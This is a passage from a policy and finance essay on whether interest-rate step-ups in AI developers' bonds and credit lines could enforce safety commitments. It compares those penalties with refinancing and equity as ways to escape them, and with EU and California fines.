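By this arithmetic, a 25 bp penalty is enough to outweigh the cost of a safety report, or of evaluator access that doesn't slow the release, if the developer has borrowed a few billion dollars in its own name. A 25 bp penalty on $2 billion of debt is $5 million a year, and Google, Meta and SpaceX each have many times that much debt. For OpenAI, the penalty would outweigh the cost of a report if it had fully drawn its credit line. For Anthropic, with an undrawn line, it would not, because the fee would change by only $1.5 million, which is less than the report costs.

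A developer might well have kept a cheap commitment anyway, as General Mills did. The clause would matter most when a competitor has just released something better and the safety team asks for a few more days. The cost of waiting is then closer to the third row of the table than to the first, and a company can decide that going ahead is worth $25 million, which OpenAI earns in about five and a half hours.

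The usual bond terms suit emissions better than they suit model releases. A developer may release several major models during the life of one bond. If the first late report raises the coupon until maturity, a second late report adds no further penalty. An annual test like the one in a loan would work better, as would a separate step-up for each miss, up to a limit.

The target has to specify the report's content as well as its date, or the company can meet it with a few thin pages. Evaluator access needs similar detail, because "access before release" in a contract could cover either two days with an early version or two weeks with the finished model and the authority to publish the results.

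Computing power is the hardest of these to define. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on the control of highly capable AI, and disbanded the team less than a year later. If a bond had contained that promise, the company and its bondholders could have argued at length over which projects counted. For example, research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves both its safety and its sales. A company that had to reserve 1% of its computing power for safety could probably meet the target by relabeling work it already does.

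### What publicity might add

As with emissions targets, publicly missing a safety target could cost a developer far more than the extra interest, even if its share price barely moved. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 0.01% fall in OpenAI's value would cost its shareholders $125 million, as much as a 25 bp step-up on $10 billion over five years. A 0.08% fall would cost them $1 billion, enough to outweigh the assumed cost of a month's delay. A verified report that a developer had released a model without its promised safety tests could plausibly cause a fall of that size, particularly if large customers have safety rules of their own.

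But investors may well approve if they learn that the company paid $25 million to start selling a model a month sooner. Releasing a model early can make a company much more money, which missing an emissions target rarely does, so the share price is a less dependable source of discipline for an AI developer than for a food company.

Anthropic could publish its evaluators' findings without borrowing, and according to Mowshowitz, it already intends to have the evaluators on site. A clause in its debt would mainly make that arrangement harder to drop quietly, but only if the terms were public. They normally would be in a bond prospectus but might not be in a private credit line.

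### Whether investors would pay for a safety label

If a safety label earned the same 1 to 2 bp discount as the sustainability label, a developer with $10 billion of bonds would save $1 million to $2 million a year. That would roughly cover one safety report, but nothing further down the table. The discount could well be lower, because many funds have promised their clients sustainable investments but few have promised safe AI.

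A better reason to expect investors to care is that an AI developer's safety could affect whether it repays. A serious accident could bring lawsuits, new restrictions and a loss of customers. Lenders receive the same interest however well a risky release goes, but they can lose their money if it goes very badly. Shareholders can gain more than they can lose. Lenders should therefore want more caution than shareholders do, and might accept a lower yield from a company that commits to it.

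SpaceX's experience shows that lenders charge more when they have doubts about AI. If a credible safety commitment removed a tenth of the 210 bp gap, SpaceX would save 21 bp, or $84 million a year on $40 billion of debt. However, lenders are more likely to be worried about the cost of chips and data centers, and whether they will ever pay for themselves, than about safety. A promise to delay models could add to those worries, because a data center with no new model to run earns less.

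Lenders also have limited reason to care about the worst outcomes. If an accident caused $1 trillion of harm to other people, a lender with $1 billion at stake would lose at most that amount. The yield lenders demand can reflect only the risk that falls on them.

A large penalty could still be a useful signal, since a developer that fully intends to wait for its evaluators could offer 200 bp at little expected cost. A commitment to publish a report on time would not work as a signal, because any developer can easily keep it.

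### Repayment, refinancing and equity

A developer could escape the penalty by paying off the debt early. Anthropic could repay $10 billion and still have most of its cash left. To prevent this, the contract would have to add the remaining penalty to the repayment price, as Berrada and colleagues suggest.

Companies with less cash could refinance, replacing old debt with new. The Business Times (June 2026), in *SpaceX bankers prepare for bond sale of at least US$20 billion*, reports that SpaceX planned its first bond sale partly to replace a temporary loan due in September 2027, about fifteen months early. If that loan had carried a safety penalty in its final year, SpaceX would have avoided it by refinancing.

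Refinancing to escape the penalty is less attractive when borrowing has become more expensive. A company whose 6.65% bond steps up by 25 bp pays 6.90%, so it would not replace that bond with private credit at 8.75%. The penalty is hardest to escape when lenders have turned against the industry, which could also be when developers feel the most pressure to release something quickly.

Access to equity funding is the more serious problem, because it limits how large a penalty a developer will accept. Anthropic's share sale raised more than five times the size of its credit line, and SpaceX's sale in June raised $75 billion, according to CBS News. At a $1.25 trillion valuation, OpenAI could replace $10 billion of debt by selling new shares worth 0.8% of the company. It wouldn't do that to avoid a penalty of $25 million a year, but it might to avoid one that could reach $1 billion.

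Lenders currently have the least influence over the developers with the most cash. If shareholders become less willing to cover developers' losses, developers will have to borrow more, and lenders will be better placed to set conditions. OpenAI, for example, is losing more each quarter than it takes in as revenue, and Radar Digital reports that it has cut its fundraising target to $20 billion.

### Stronger loan terms

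The simplest way to raise the penalty is a larger step-up. Ordinary bonds already allow increases of up to 200 bp after a credit downgrade. On $10 billion of debt, a 200 bp step-up would cost $200 million a year, and over five years it would reach the $1 billion needed for a month's delay. On SpaceX's $25 billion of bonds, it would cost $500 million a year.

Lenders could instead require the developer to repay the debt after a miss. The cost would depend on the terms on which it could borrow again. If SpaceX had to replace $25 billion of bonds at 6.65% with private credit at 8.75%, it would pay an extra $525 million a year, about the same as a 210 bp step-up. In a calm market, it could borrow again at nearly the old rate and would pay little more than fees. Repayment would be an inconvenience for Anthropic, but OpenAI would have to find $10 billion at short notice, which would be like another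 quarter of losses.

With a credit line, banks have the milder option of refusing new drawings until the borrower has met its commitment. This avoids the problem that a borrower pays almost no interest on an undrawn line, so raising the rate would have little effect. OpenAI might take a refusal seriously because it relies on outside money, but Anthropic could ignore it for years.

The harshest term would treat a missed safety commitment as a default. Large loan agreements often contain a cross-default clause, which lets lenders act if the borrower defaults on other debt, so one late report could put all of a company's borrowing at risk. Lenders would be unlikely to enforce a penalty so far out of proportion to the breach. They usually waive a breach in return for a fee or tighter terms, especially when the borrower can still pay. A developer that expects a waiver has little to fear from the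 default term, so a moderate step-up that applies automatically may well influence it more.

### Fines under EU and California law

Some of these commitments are already legal duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. A developer that breaks these rules, or its own framework, can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A 25 bp step-up on $10 billion of debt costs $25 million a year, 25 times that maximum. The maximum is also less than the assumed cost of writing the report, though a developer that broke the rules repeatedly could owe it many times.

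The European Union's AI Act allows far larger fines. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If revenue held at its latest quarterly rate for a year, 3% would be $1.2 billion for OpenAI and $2 billion for Anthropic. Based on 2025 revenue, it would be about $6 billion for Meta and $12 billion for Alphabet.

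| Sanction | Cost to OpenAI | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| 25 bp step-up on $10 billion | $25 million a year | A missed target |
| 200 bp step-up on $10 billion | $200 million a year | A missed target |
| Forced repayment of $10 billion, replaced at a rate 210 bp higher | $210 million a year | Lenders enforce the clause |
| California civil penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | The state's attorney general sues and wins |
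| EU fine | Up to about $1.2 billion | The Commission finds a breach and imposes the maximum |

The maximum EU fine on OpenAI would equal 48 years of the 25 bp step-up. But a regulator has to find the breach, prove it and choose an amount, and the company can appeal. If a developer saw a 2% chance of a fine at half the maximum, the expected fine would be $12 million, less than half of one year's step-up. A contract that raises the rate automatically can therefore deter a minor breach more strongly than the fine, even though the maximum fine is much larger.

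For a serious breach, the law is stronger than a bond's step-up clause. The European Commission can restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market, which would cost the developer far more than any plausible step-up. The law also applies without the developer's consent, and the developer can't avoid it by selling shares instead of bonds.

A loan clause would add most where the law requires little. California requires a developer to disclose the extent to which it used outside evaluators, but doesn't require it to use any. Neither law requires developers to reserve a share of computing power for safety research. A 25 bp step-up could help to close only the gap in evaluator access, at a developer with several billion dollars of its own debt and a release schedule that gives evaluators time to work.
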